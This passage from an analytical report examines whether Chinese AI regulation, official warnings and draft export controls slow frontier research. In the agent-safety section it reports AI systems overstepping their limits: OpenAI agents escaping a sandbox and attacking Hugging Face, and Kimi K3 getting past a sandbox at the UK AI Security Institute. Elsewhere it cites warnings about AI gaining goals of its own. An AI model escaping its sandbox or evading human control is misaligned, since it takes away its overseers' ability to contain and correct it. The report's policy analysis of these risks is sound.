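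Fear of punishment also had an effect. A tablet made by iFlytek allegedly produced a passage criticising Mao Zedong. The company's founder had to apologise, and its shares fell 10% in a day. Chang also noted that officials had blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers around the world share models and code. The block affected research more directly than the approval rules did, because engineers used the site to build models.

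*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that some of the delays lasted several months and that the companies that gave up on generative AI turned to industrial uses. These companies stopped work that might have led to the frontier because of an official rule, so the change was a side effect of content control. It is also the change one would expect if Beijing preferred practical applications to frontier research.

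The loss to research depends on which companies left. If most were small firms that could never have paid for a frontier training run, the loss was small, but Sheehan does not say which companies they were or how many. Chang's examples of pragmatic companies are SenseTime, which sold tools for finance and marketing, and Alibaba, which was trying chatbots on its shopping sites. Alibaba went on to develop Qwen, one of the best-known families of open-weight models, so its early interest in shopping assistants did not keep it out of frontier research.

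The companies that waited did not necessarily stop research either. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), Baidu gave invited users a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. The public could not use it until about five months later. Baidu probably lost some revenue and some feedback from the wider public, but it could keep improving the model. Chinese models were already well behind American ones when the rules took effect, so the rules cannot have caused the original gap.

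Approvals became much more common after that. The CAC accepted 64 services in 2023, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 238 for 2024. The total had reached 796 by 28 February 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 20 in 2024 to about 35 afterwards. The wait did not necessarily become shorter, since more companies may have applied. But the CAC was clearly not trying to keep the generative AI sector small, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 showed that Chinese laboratories had not accepted staying far behind the frontier.

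### Cycles of control and relaxation

Singer and Sheehan explain the change by dividing Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. In the "Go-Go Era", which lasted until early 2020, the government invested heavily and regulated little. The "Crackdown Era" followed and lasted until late 2022. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy had recovered quickly from the first pandemic lockdown, so officials felt secure enough to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion and write the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

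ChatGPT's arrival, together with economic growth of only 3.1% in 2022, began the "Catch-Up Era". At first the CAC acted as it had during the crackdown. Its April 2023 draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and answers, which is impossible with a language model. Scholars published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and by July the agencies had softened the text. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar listed among the drafters of both technical standards, expressed the new mood in an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

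Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators also came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's mistake about Tiananmen reaches one person, whereas a post on the same subject can reach millions. If so, the relaxation would be more durable, because it would not depend on the economy staying weak or on Chinese companies being behind.

Singer and Sheehan date the current "Crossroads Era" from DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Their four periods are too few to establish a regular cycle, particularly since they chose the dates in hindsight. Even so, the Chinese government has added many rules since early 2025, as it did the last time it felt secure. Most of the known additions concern what users see and how products interact with them.

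### Labels, human-like chatbots and the missing AI law

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The labels include visible notices and hidden tags in the file that let other software recognise the content. The requirement creates work for product engineers but doesn't limit what a laboratory may train.

Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. They are part of what Sheehan describes as a wider effort to reduce psychological harm to users. Some products disappeared as a result. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would withdraw such features (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). Both companies also build frontier models, but closing a companion feature does not change the underlying model and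 may even free some chips.

Wang Changqing, an official at the state body that manages China's internet addresses, counted about 20 new AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). They include rules on ethics and the protection of minors, though his count may also include guidelines that promote AI in particular sectors. The same article quotes a MiniMax employee, Shen Juncheng, praising the policies. Someone of that name is also among the main drafters of the 2025 technical standard, so he may have helped write some of what he praised.

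China still has no comprehensive AI law like the European Union's. Officials and scholars discussed one during the crackdown years, but the government put it off when catching up became more urgent. In June 2026 Sheehan still described narrow rules as China's alternative to such a law. A general law could affect frontier research by regulating the development of models as well as services, and could end the exemption in Article 2. The agencies could make the same changes by replacing the Interim Measures, which would probably be quicker.

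### Sheehan's case that regulation and competitiveness can coexist

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government tests of powerful models thirty days before their release. Two weeks earlier he had cancelled the signing of a stricter version, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sheehan replied that China had largely caught up during four years in which it had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world.

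He gives several reasons why the rules did less damage than one might expect. Chinese officials follow a motto of "small, fast, flexible", writing narrow rules on single problems and leaving the details to technical standards that companies help shape. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but years of meetings with companies and reviews of test results have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

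Sheehan thinks money, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy, and he does not claim that regulation helped China catch up. He credits capital and computing power with helping American companies regain some of their lead over the past year. Lu Wei, vice-chairman of an industry group that the CAC supervises, made a stronger claim for regulation, telling Mint that security "safeguards innovation". The clearest early effects of China's rules were delays and departures, which give little support to his claim.

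China's experience refutes the prediction that rules this heavy must leave a country far behind, but it doesn't reveal how good Chinese models would have been without them. If computing power matters as much as Sheehan thinks, the effects of the chip shortage could hide a loss of a few months to regulation. The rules require tests of a finished model's answers and exempt research, so Sheehan's argument is of little use in predicting what would happen if a government limited training itself, as restraining frontier research would require.

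### Whether lost sales reduce research

Approval rules could still slow research by cutting the income that pays for it. Moonshot releases a major model every six months, so a wait of two to five months would take up between a third and five-sixths of each model's time as the company's best product in China. With a five-month wait, Moonshot could sell a model for only a month before replacing it, and could not easily earn back the training cost.

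In practice the loss is probably much smaller. The standard calls for an in-house assessment after an important update, which suggests that a company with an approved service does not have to repeat the full official review each time. The Interim Measures also leave companies free to sell abroad while they wait for approval, although officials have discussed limiting this. Companies may also be able to earn income from business customers, depending on how the CAC interprets "the public".

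Many leading laboratories do not depend on chatbot sales. Alibaba and Tencent earn most of their money from other businesses, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have had no trouble finding investors. Investors base their decisions partly on expected sales, so a permanent barrier to the Chinese market would eventually reduce investment, but a wait of a few months is unlikely to deter them from funding a company with a strong model.

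According to Mint, the cost of compliance will favour rich companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and the limits on data and content will fall hardest on consumer products. Small companies that depend on a single app are therefore most at risk. Many of them build on someone else's model and do no frontier research. An exception would be a start-up that trains its own model and has no other income, because it would face the full official review and need its first product to succeed before its money ran out.

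The rules are much lighter for companies that sell AI to factories. The Interim Measures cover chatbots offered to the public but not inspection systems used only by a manufacturer's own staff. This may have pushed some developers towards industry, which is also where the government wants more AI. But a government trying to shift effort from research to applications would have little reason to exempt research while delaying the release of public chatbots, which are also practical applications.

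## Official warnings about loss of control and the response to calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials have warned since 2024 that AI could escape human control, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published an article mentioning a possible threat to human survival. This fear is the most obvious reason to restrain frontier research, because the danger would come from the most capable models. But so far officials have mainly told developers to keep AI agents under control, and they are not known to have limited training. When American AI executives called for a slower pace, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, and prominent advisers later said China should not slow down without good reason.

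### Musk's reported warning in 2023

To support his prediction that the Party would not allow AGI, Tegmark told CNBC that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had described to him a "high level meeting" with Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk said he had warned them that if AGI arrived, the Party would lose control of China to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Tegmark said that some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that", and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

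In the CNBC report, which Newsio reproduces, Tegmark was repeating what Musk had told him about the meeting, and he did not name the officials or give a date. CNBC asked the Chinese foreign ministry and Tesla about the meeting, but its report includes no reply from either.

Musk may well have said this, but the claim about its effect is weaker. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, so the rules that followed the meeting were not its first. Tegmark may have meant the CAC's April 2023 draft, which dealt with chatbots' answers and training data. The final version in July exempted laboratories that do not serve the public. Officials newly alarmed about superintelligence would be unlikely to exempt laboratories that might build it.

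Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China disagreed with Tegmark in the same report. She said people had made similar predictions about the internet, all of them wrong, and that China would "attempt to dominate AGI" while limiting what the technology could do at home. Her comparison works only if the Party can control a very capable AI roughly as it controls websites, which Tegmark thinks is impossible. The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese leaders believe they can stay in control.

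### The warnings since 2024

Outlook India, drawing partly on Reuters, traces the official loss-of-control scenario to a safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, raised the subject at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026. Two longer texts followed that autumn.

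| Text | Who is behind it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety framework, September 2024 | Published under the CAC's guidance | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| Revised framework, September 2025 | CAC | AI might do this after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence |
| Speech, June 2026 | Premier Li Qiang | "Losing control of technology", and ethical lapses |
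| Essay, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Hostile groups and foreign powers using AI against China |
| Article in Qiushi, November 2026 | Qing Yuan, with no post given | AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival |

Li is the most senior figure here, but his remark is the vaguest. He was speaking about frontier technology in general, with AI as his example, and concluded that governments must regulate fast enough to keep up. In August 2024, Sheehan (2024) described safety as a rising priority for Beijing that was still linked to geopolitical competition, and Chen's essay is an example of that combination.

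### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen is both minister and Party secretary of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. His signed essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the CAC. As Halter notes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), Chen borrowed phrases from Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A serving minister who writes under his own name and follows Xi's language this closely is almost certainly expressing an approved position.

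Chen first warned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply. This could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to the translation in NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, a Bloomberg report. He then turned to cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. His other concerns were spying and data leaks, American control of key technology, strain on China's system of social governance, and changes in warfare.

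Some of these concerns involve AI that people struggle to control. In the Chinese extracts published by the finance site JRJ, Chen mentions opaque algorithms, automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and agent software that outsiders can take over remotely. But the columnist Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen does not mention human extinction. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official essay on "AI anquan" can deal mostly with spies and saboteurs.

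Chen's proposed remedies would not slow frontier research. He called for a platform to supervise AI security, better early warning and stronger laws. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he also wanted more research on the basic principles of AI, on chips and on the software used to build models, along with faster construction of data and computing infrastructure. These proposals follow from the dangers he described, because if American models can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, a security minister has good reason to want Chinese models that can find them first. He also wrote that the side with the more precise algorithms takes the initiative on the battlefield.

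Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the essay as a sign that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with rivals rather than a shared human cause. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, relayed his view from the New York Times. Gao thought Chen was also telling Chinese companies that international safety agreements would not take priority over political security. A government with that attitude might restrict what its laboratories share with foreigners, but it would have little reason to make the laboratories less capable.

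### The Qiushi article

The article closest to the fears of American AI researchers appeared two months later, in the 16 November 2026 issue of Qiushi, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The author also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks "threatening human survival".

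An intelligence explosion usually means recursive self-improvement that runs faster than people can follow. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of progress. Qing may therefore have had a less specific mechanism in mind, but the warning about human survival is just as serious on either reading. Elsewhere in the article, Qing wrote that advanced agents already showed signs of continuous self-evolution.

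According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But an expert commentary on the CAC's website had already described the 2025 framework as a guard against risks to human survival and development. The CAC's readers are mostly companies and officials who deal with the internet, while Qiushi's include Party officials of every kind.

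The article's authority is less clear. Qiushi publishes speeches by Xi as well as articles by officials and scholars, and these do not carry equal weight. Qing's byline gives no post or institution, and the name may be a pseudonym. In the article's several quotations from Xi, he refers to "governance challenges" and to keeping AI safe and controllable, but the sentence on human survival is Qing's own. Some readers therefore take it as the journal's opinion and not as a change of policy. On 27 November Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word in a column of its own, so the editors evidently stood by it. Even so, an article in Qiushi is not binding on ministries or laboratories.

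Qing did not ask for slower research either. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing concluded from these dangers that no country can cope alone. The article recommends better tools for detecting risks, "red lines" for safety and "reasonable room for experiment" for industry, but it does not specify where any red line should be. It also recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. These proposals are modest compared with the risk of human extinction that Qing had just raised, and they suggest that the warning had not yet changed what Qing wanted governments to do.

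Other Party publications have taken a different view. In June 2026 Qiushi's website carried an essay by Yang Jianlei from the journal Hongqi Wengao, who wrote that AI is a tool without consciousness, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgements. He wanted China to move from following other countries in AI to leading them. In January the People's Daily had published a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The Party's editors evidently allow some debate on the subject, so it is risky to infer policy from any single article.

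### What developers have to do

The 2025 framework added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Officials have begun turning this principle into rules for AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act without waiting for instructions at each step.

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must become better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. The policy also calls for protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change a model's behaviour.

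The authorities have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance against frontier models that escape sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test software, and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July.

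Outlook India's fairly detailed account of the frameworks, the May policy and the draft standard mentions no limit on training. It describes no compute threshold above which a laboratory would need permission for a training run, and no rule that a laboratory must pause when a model shows a dangerous ability. Outlook India concludes that Beijing has not adopted a broad slowdown. The standard is still a draft, so its terms could change.

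The agent rules will probably affect practical applications more than frontier research. AI Plus calls for very wide use of agents, and the companies that sell them will have to build in the controls. But a strict standard could also slow frontier developers if they had to retrain models that failed its tests. The effect on frontier research would be greater if the standard covered agents that laboratories use only for their own research, because Chinese laboratories increasingly want AI to help build new models. The 2023 chatbot rules exempt such internal work.

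In August 2026 researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Chinese officials a reason to act against the company. Wang warned about this kind of behaviour a few weeks later. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident, and there is no report that officials told it to stop work. By late November the main reported threat to Kimi K4's timetable was the American rule on overseas data centres.

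Officials may react differently to a Chinese model that is as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. A Zhipu co-founder predicted that China would have one before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS estimated February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* in July. Sheehan said on the programme that most compliance work at Chinese AI companies concerns political and social content. He thought the machinery built for that work could handle cyber risks "about as smoothly as a country can". The CAC could, for example, add hacking to the tests that chatbots must already pass. That would give officials a say over a dangerous model's release but not its training.

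A comprehensive AI law could still limit training, and Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper.

### Replies from officials, state media and a researcher

On 12 September 2026, the day before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed. Chen did not mention the proposal, and Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

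Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the official reply two days later. He said China wanted all sides to promote an open and inclusive approach to AI, and warned that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global governance. But he did not directly address slowing down, according to Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, read the response as a dismissal. That fairly describes Guo's tone, though he left Beijing free to discuss the pace of research later.

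The state-owned Global Times was blunter, with one commentary accusing Amodei of wanting to stifle China's progress and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) quoted Chinese observers who called the American debate a "silent AI Cold War". The newspaper often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, so its words are weak evidence of what the leadership would accept.

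But the complaint in the commentary has some basis. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible, but he also warned that China could gain geopolitical dominance if America held back and China did not. His company supports tighter controls on chip exports. A country that is behind and short of chips has good reason to refuse a slowdown that would keep it behind, even if its leaders fear the technology. China's refusal therefore doesn't show that its leaders think loss of control is unlikely.

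Some researchers in Chinese laboratories share this distrust. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral in China. He expected AI to match his own skill within about a year, but wrote that other companies' models would keep developing even if he slacked off. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, and outlets including the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically. Liu was speaking for himself, but judging by the post, he probably did not feel that his government was holding him back.

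### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November, and both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Chinese experts replied on 2 December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, according to a South China Morning Post account relayed by the Free Press Journal.

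Gao Wen gave the firmest answer to calls for a slowdown. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University who now directs an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, said the pace of AI development should depend on evidence and markets, not on powerful people with vested interests. He used civil aviation as his model because strict safety rules have not stopped engineers from improving aircraft. He also wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents. The comparison supports safety rules more clearly than leaving the pace to the market,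 since regulators can keep a new aircraft on the ground until its manufacturer shows it is safe.

Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This makes Gao's exception hard to apply. If nobody can tell before training which system will rewrite its goals, regulators must either test the finished model or restrict more training runs. Gao's exception also covers only part of what worries Amodei, because an AI could design a much more capable successor without changing its own goals.

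According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue thought recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. The panel thus took the danger seriously but still opposed a general slowdown.

Gao, Gong and Xue cannot set policy. They are scholars whom officials may consult and ignore, whereas Chen and Wang hold government posts and Guo speaks for a ministry. The scholars' views are useful mainly as a guide to the advice the leadership hears. Gao also runs a research laboratory, so he has his own interest in research continuing. Still, if Beijing had quietly decided to hold back frontier research, one of its own strategy advisers would be unlikely to argue so openly against it.

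### What the dialogue with Washington commits China to

After Xi met Trump in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. As described so far, neither arrangement restricts which models laboratories can train. Gong said in Hong Kong that the two sides still needed to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report.

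After meeting Xi again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said on 20 November that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Joint guardrails could in principle include a limit on training that binds both countries, but neither government is known to have published such a limit. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, and in early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear.

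## Controls on exporting models, foreign funding and researchers' travel

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the core technology of the most advanced Chinese AI models abroad. Earlier that year officials had ordered Meta to undo its purchase of a Chinese-founded start-up and discussed limits on who may fund AI companies. These controls treat advanced AI as a national asset but do not limit what a laboratory may train on machines in China. They could slow frontier research as a side effect, mainly at laboratories that train abroad.

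### The commerce ministry's meetings

In mid-2026, the Ministry of Commerce held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign users' access to AI models, and the NDRC also took part. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the discussions. Officials considered limits on both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones. According to one source, they also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund Chinese start-ups. Two of the sources said that the scope was still open and that the limits might apply only to future models.

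Chinese officials had American models in mind. Two sources said the officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. They also had a recent example of a government restricting foreign access to a model. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos and another model, Fable, although it later lifted the controls on Fable.

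Chinese legal experts had outlined a stricter system at a roundtable in May, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from releasing them publicly, or allowed to offer them only within China. Even these strictest rules would have restricted the release of models, not their training.

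### What the draft catalogue covers

Since 2001, the ministry has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added speech and text recognition and personalised recommendations, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) reported that a Chinese trade expert, Cui Fan, advised ByteDance to consider halting the sale talks.

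On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export controls. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

The proposed bans mostly concern security. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and agents for defence or core government systems. The bans also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

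The licensing rules affect frontier laboratories more. They cover a large model's core technology, which includes its weights (the trained parameters), architecture, source code and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
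- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

A separate item covers models trained on "important data", which the CAC defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, implies that the controls apply only to models that meet both this item and the parameter test. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the two as separate, so the controls would cover more models. A company is exempt from the data item if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its use and it meets several safety conditions, or if the data is lawfully public. It would still have to check its model against the three tests above.

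Few models are large enough to meet the numerical tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the computing threshold. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

Many Chinese laboratories use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each fragment of text. A model with this design can pass the parameter test and still fall far short of the compute test. For example, a model that uses 50 billion of its 2 trillion parameters at a time needs about a fortieth of the calculations it would need if it used them all.

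The top-ten test is much less precise. The ministries would consider overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but they don't name a ranking body. ChinaTalk points out that a place in the top ten on one narrow measure might be enough. Officials would therefore have a lot of discretion over smaller models.

### Taking Kimi K3 and its successor abroad

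Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its core technology meets one of the tests. But Moonshot has published the weights, and the ministries would exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A foreign company could keep running its downloaded copy. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner any covered source code it had kept private.

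The draft would matter more for the next model. Suppose that Kimi K4 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, that Moonshot has not yet published it, and that the final rules match the draft. The commerce ministry's answers to reporters on 16 October indicate how officials would treat each way of taking it abroad:

| What Moonshot does with Kimi K4 | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the model export controls |
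| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Outside the model export controls |
| Releases it as open source | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Gives a foreign bank the weights to run on the bank's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

The ministry said automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they declared what they were sending. Akin says the ministry has not released all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the exemptions before the final rules take effect. Moonshot would want those rules to confirm that publishing weights without the training code counts as open source.

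The draft is more permissive towards open releases than the legal experts' proposal in May, but under an automatic licence a laboratory would still have to declare each covered release to the ministry. Officials could later require an ordinary licence if they became worried about a particular kind of model.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Bloomberg still called the catalogue a draft two days later, and Akin's analysis of 20 November describes its scope as unsettled.

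Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies before making them, as well as exports they had begun but not completed. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), they must identify the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value. Registration is not the same as a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks officials are collecting information to decide what to license.

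### Laboratories that train abroad

The draft comes closest to restricting research when a Chinese laboratory trains a model on computers abroad. Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power overseas, would have to send its code and model design out of China before training could start. If the design had 2 trillion parameters, the ministry might treat both the code and the design as core technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that a transfer may count as an export even if the company keeps control of the technology abroad.

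The ministry would offer automatic licences for data centres that Chinese companies build and operate abroad, and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Its list of eligible cases is open-ended but does not explicitly mention servers rented from a foreign company. If rented servers needed ordinary licences, Moonshot could need permission from two governments for one training run. Its supplier might need an American licence under the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, and Moonshot might need a Chinese licence to send its code abroad.

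The exceptions suggest that officials wanted to avoid this kind of harm. The draft restricts exports of design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, but the ministry would automatically license companies to send their designs to foreign factories for production. It also wants to make it easier for companies to take part in work on international technical standards. A ministry trying to restrain frontier research would have little reason to make these exceptions.

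Laboratories might also avoid the controls by keeping their models just below 2 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk notes. That would slow frontier research if they would otherwise have trained larger and better models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, but this was before the draft appeared, so it doesn't show how Alibaba will respond. The incentive to stay below the threshold is probably weak for a company that trains in China and sells access online, because it could do both without an export licence.

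### Weaker hacking abilities and withheld weights

In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with less ability to attack computer systems. Tencent had removed some of these abilities from Hy4 before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

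These releases followed the October draft, but Ding and Anderson do not report that officials ordered the changes. The companies had other reasons for caution. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months ahead of the draft. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers have to pay for access to a model they cannot run themselves.

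The draft gives companies a strong reason to remove hacking abilities from the models they publish. Open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, but these would cover only restricted technologies, not banned ones. A company that published a model able to write the kind of malicious code described in the draft might therefore be exporting a banned technology. It would have less reason to withhold the weights of a model without such abilities.

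The effect on research depends on how the company weakens the model. If it trains a finished model to refuse requests for cyberattacks, much of the underlying skill may remain, and the company can keep an unrestricted copy for its own researchers. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, described a more thorough method of removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. A model trained this way would lack some of the skill even when the company's own researchers used it. It might also be worse at repairing software, since finding and fixing a weakness require some of the same knowledge. But Bloomberg found that the recent models had better defensive abilities, so any loss there was probably small.

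Chinese authorities are also unlikely to want their laboratories to lose these skills altogether. Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 sells cybersecurity products to government agencies, has said that China needs its own version of Mythos. The reported changes therefore seem to limit what companies release more than what they study. New standards could affect training more, since an NDRC official said in early November that China intended to build security measures into the development process.

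Alibaba's decision could have a larger effect on other laboratories. When a company publishes a model's weights and architecture, engineers elsewhere can study the design and build on it. ChinaTalk credits this openness with helping Chinese companies win trust, attract foreign users and compete with American laboratories. If more companies withheld their best models, each would have to work out more for itself. One withheld flagship isn't enough evidence of such a change, but Alibaba's choice matters because its Qwen models are among the world's most downloaded.

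### Protecting an asset and losing customers

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Many observers see a strategic motive too. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 says China is at or near the front in most of the listed technologies, and compares them to family assets that the country has decided to protect. It adds that the controls give China bargaining power against American chip restrictions. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia described the controls as a response to Western demands for control over key technologies, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

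All these explanations imply that Beijing considers frontier models valuable or dangerous enough to guard, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest in them. In recent years the catalogue has mostly covered technologies such as rare-earth processing and battery materials, and nobody thinks those controls mean China wants to abandon the industries. But China leads the world in rare earths, whereas its AI laboratories are still trying to catch up with American ones. The laboratories also rely more on foreign computing power and on attracting users abroad, so controls could harm them more.

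Bloomberg expected the restrictions to hamper the development of larger models. Lost sales would be the most direct cause, but the draft would not restrict the main online services. It would mostly affect customers who want to run an unpublished model on their own machines, such as a bank that cannot send its records to China. It could also affect sales through foreign cloud companies. Z.ai, for example, offers models on Amazon's cloud, and a large unpublished model would probably need an ordinary licence to run there.

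Chinese developers may lose customers before officials refuse any export licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) suggests that Indian businesses could face uncertainty over future releases and commercial use. A company choosing a model for the next five years might pick a slightly worse one if its updates were guaranteed. Losing such customers would reduce the income available for Chinese research, although the loss would be hard to distinguish from losses caused by ordinary competition.

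### Foreign buyers and investors

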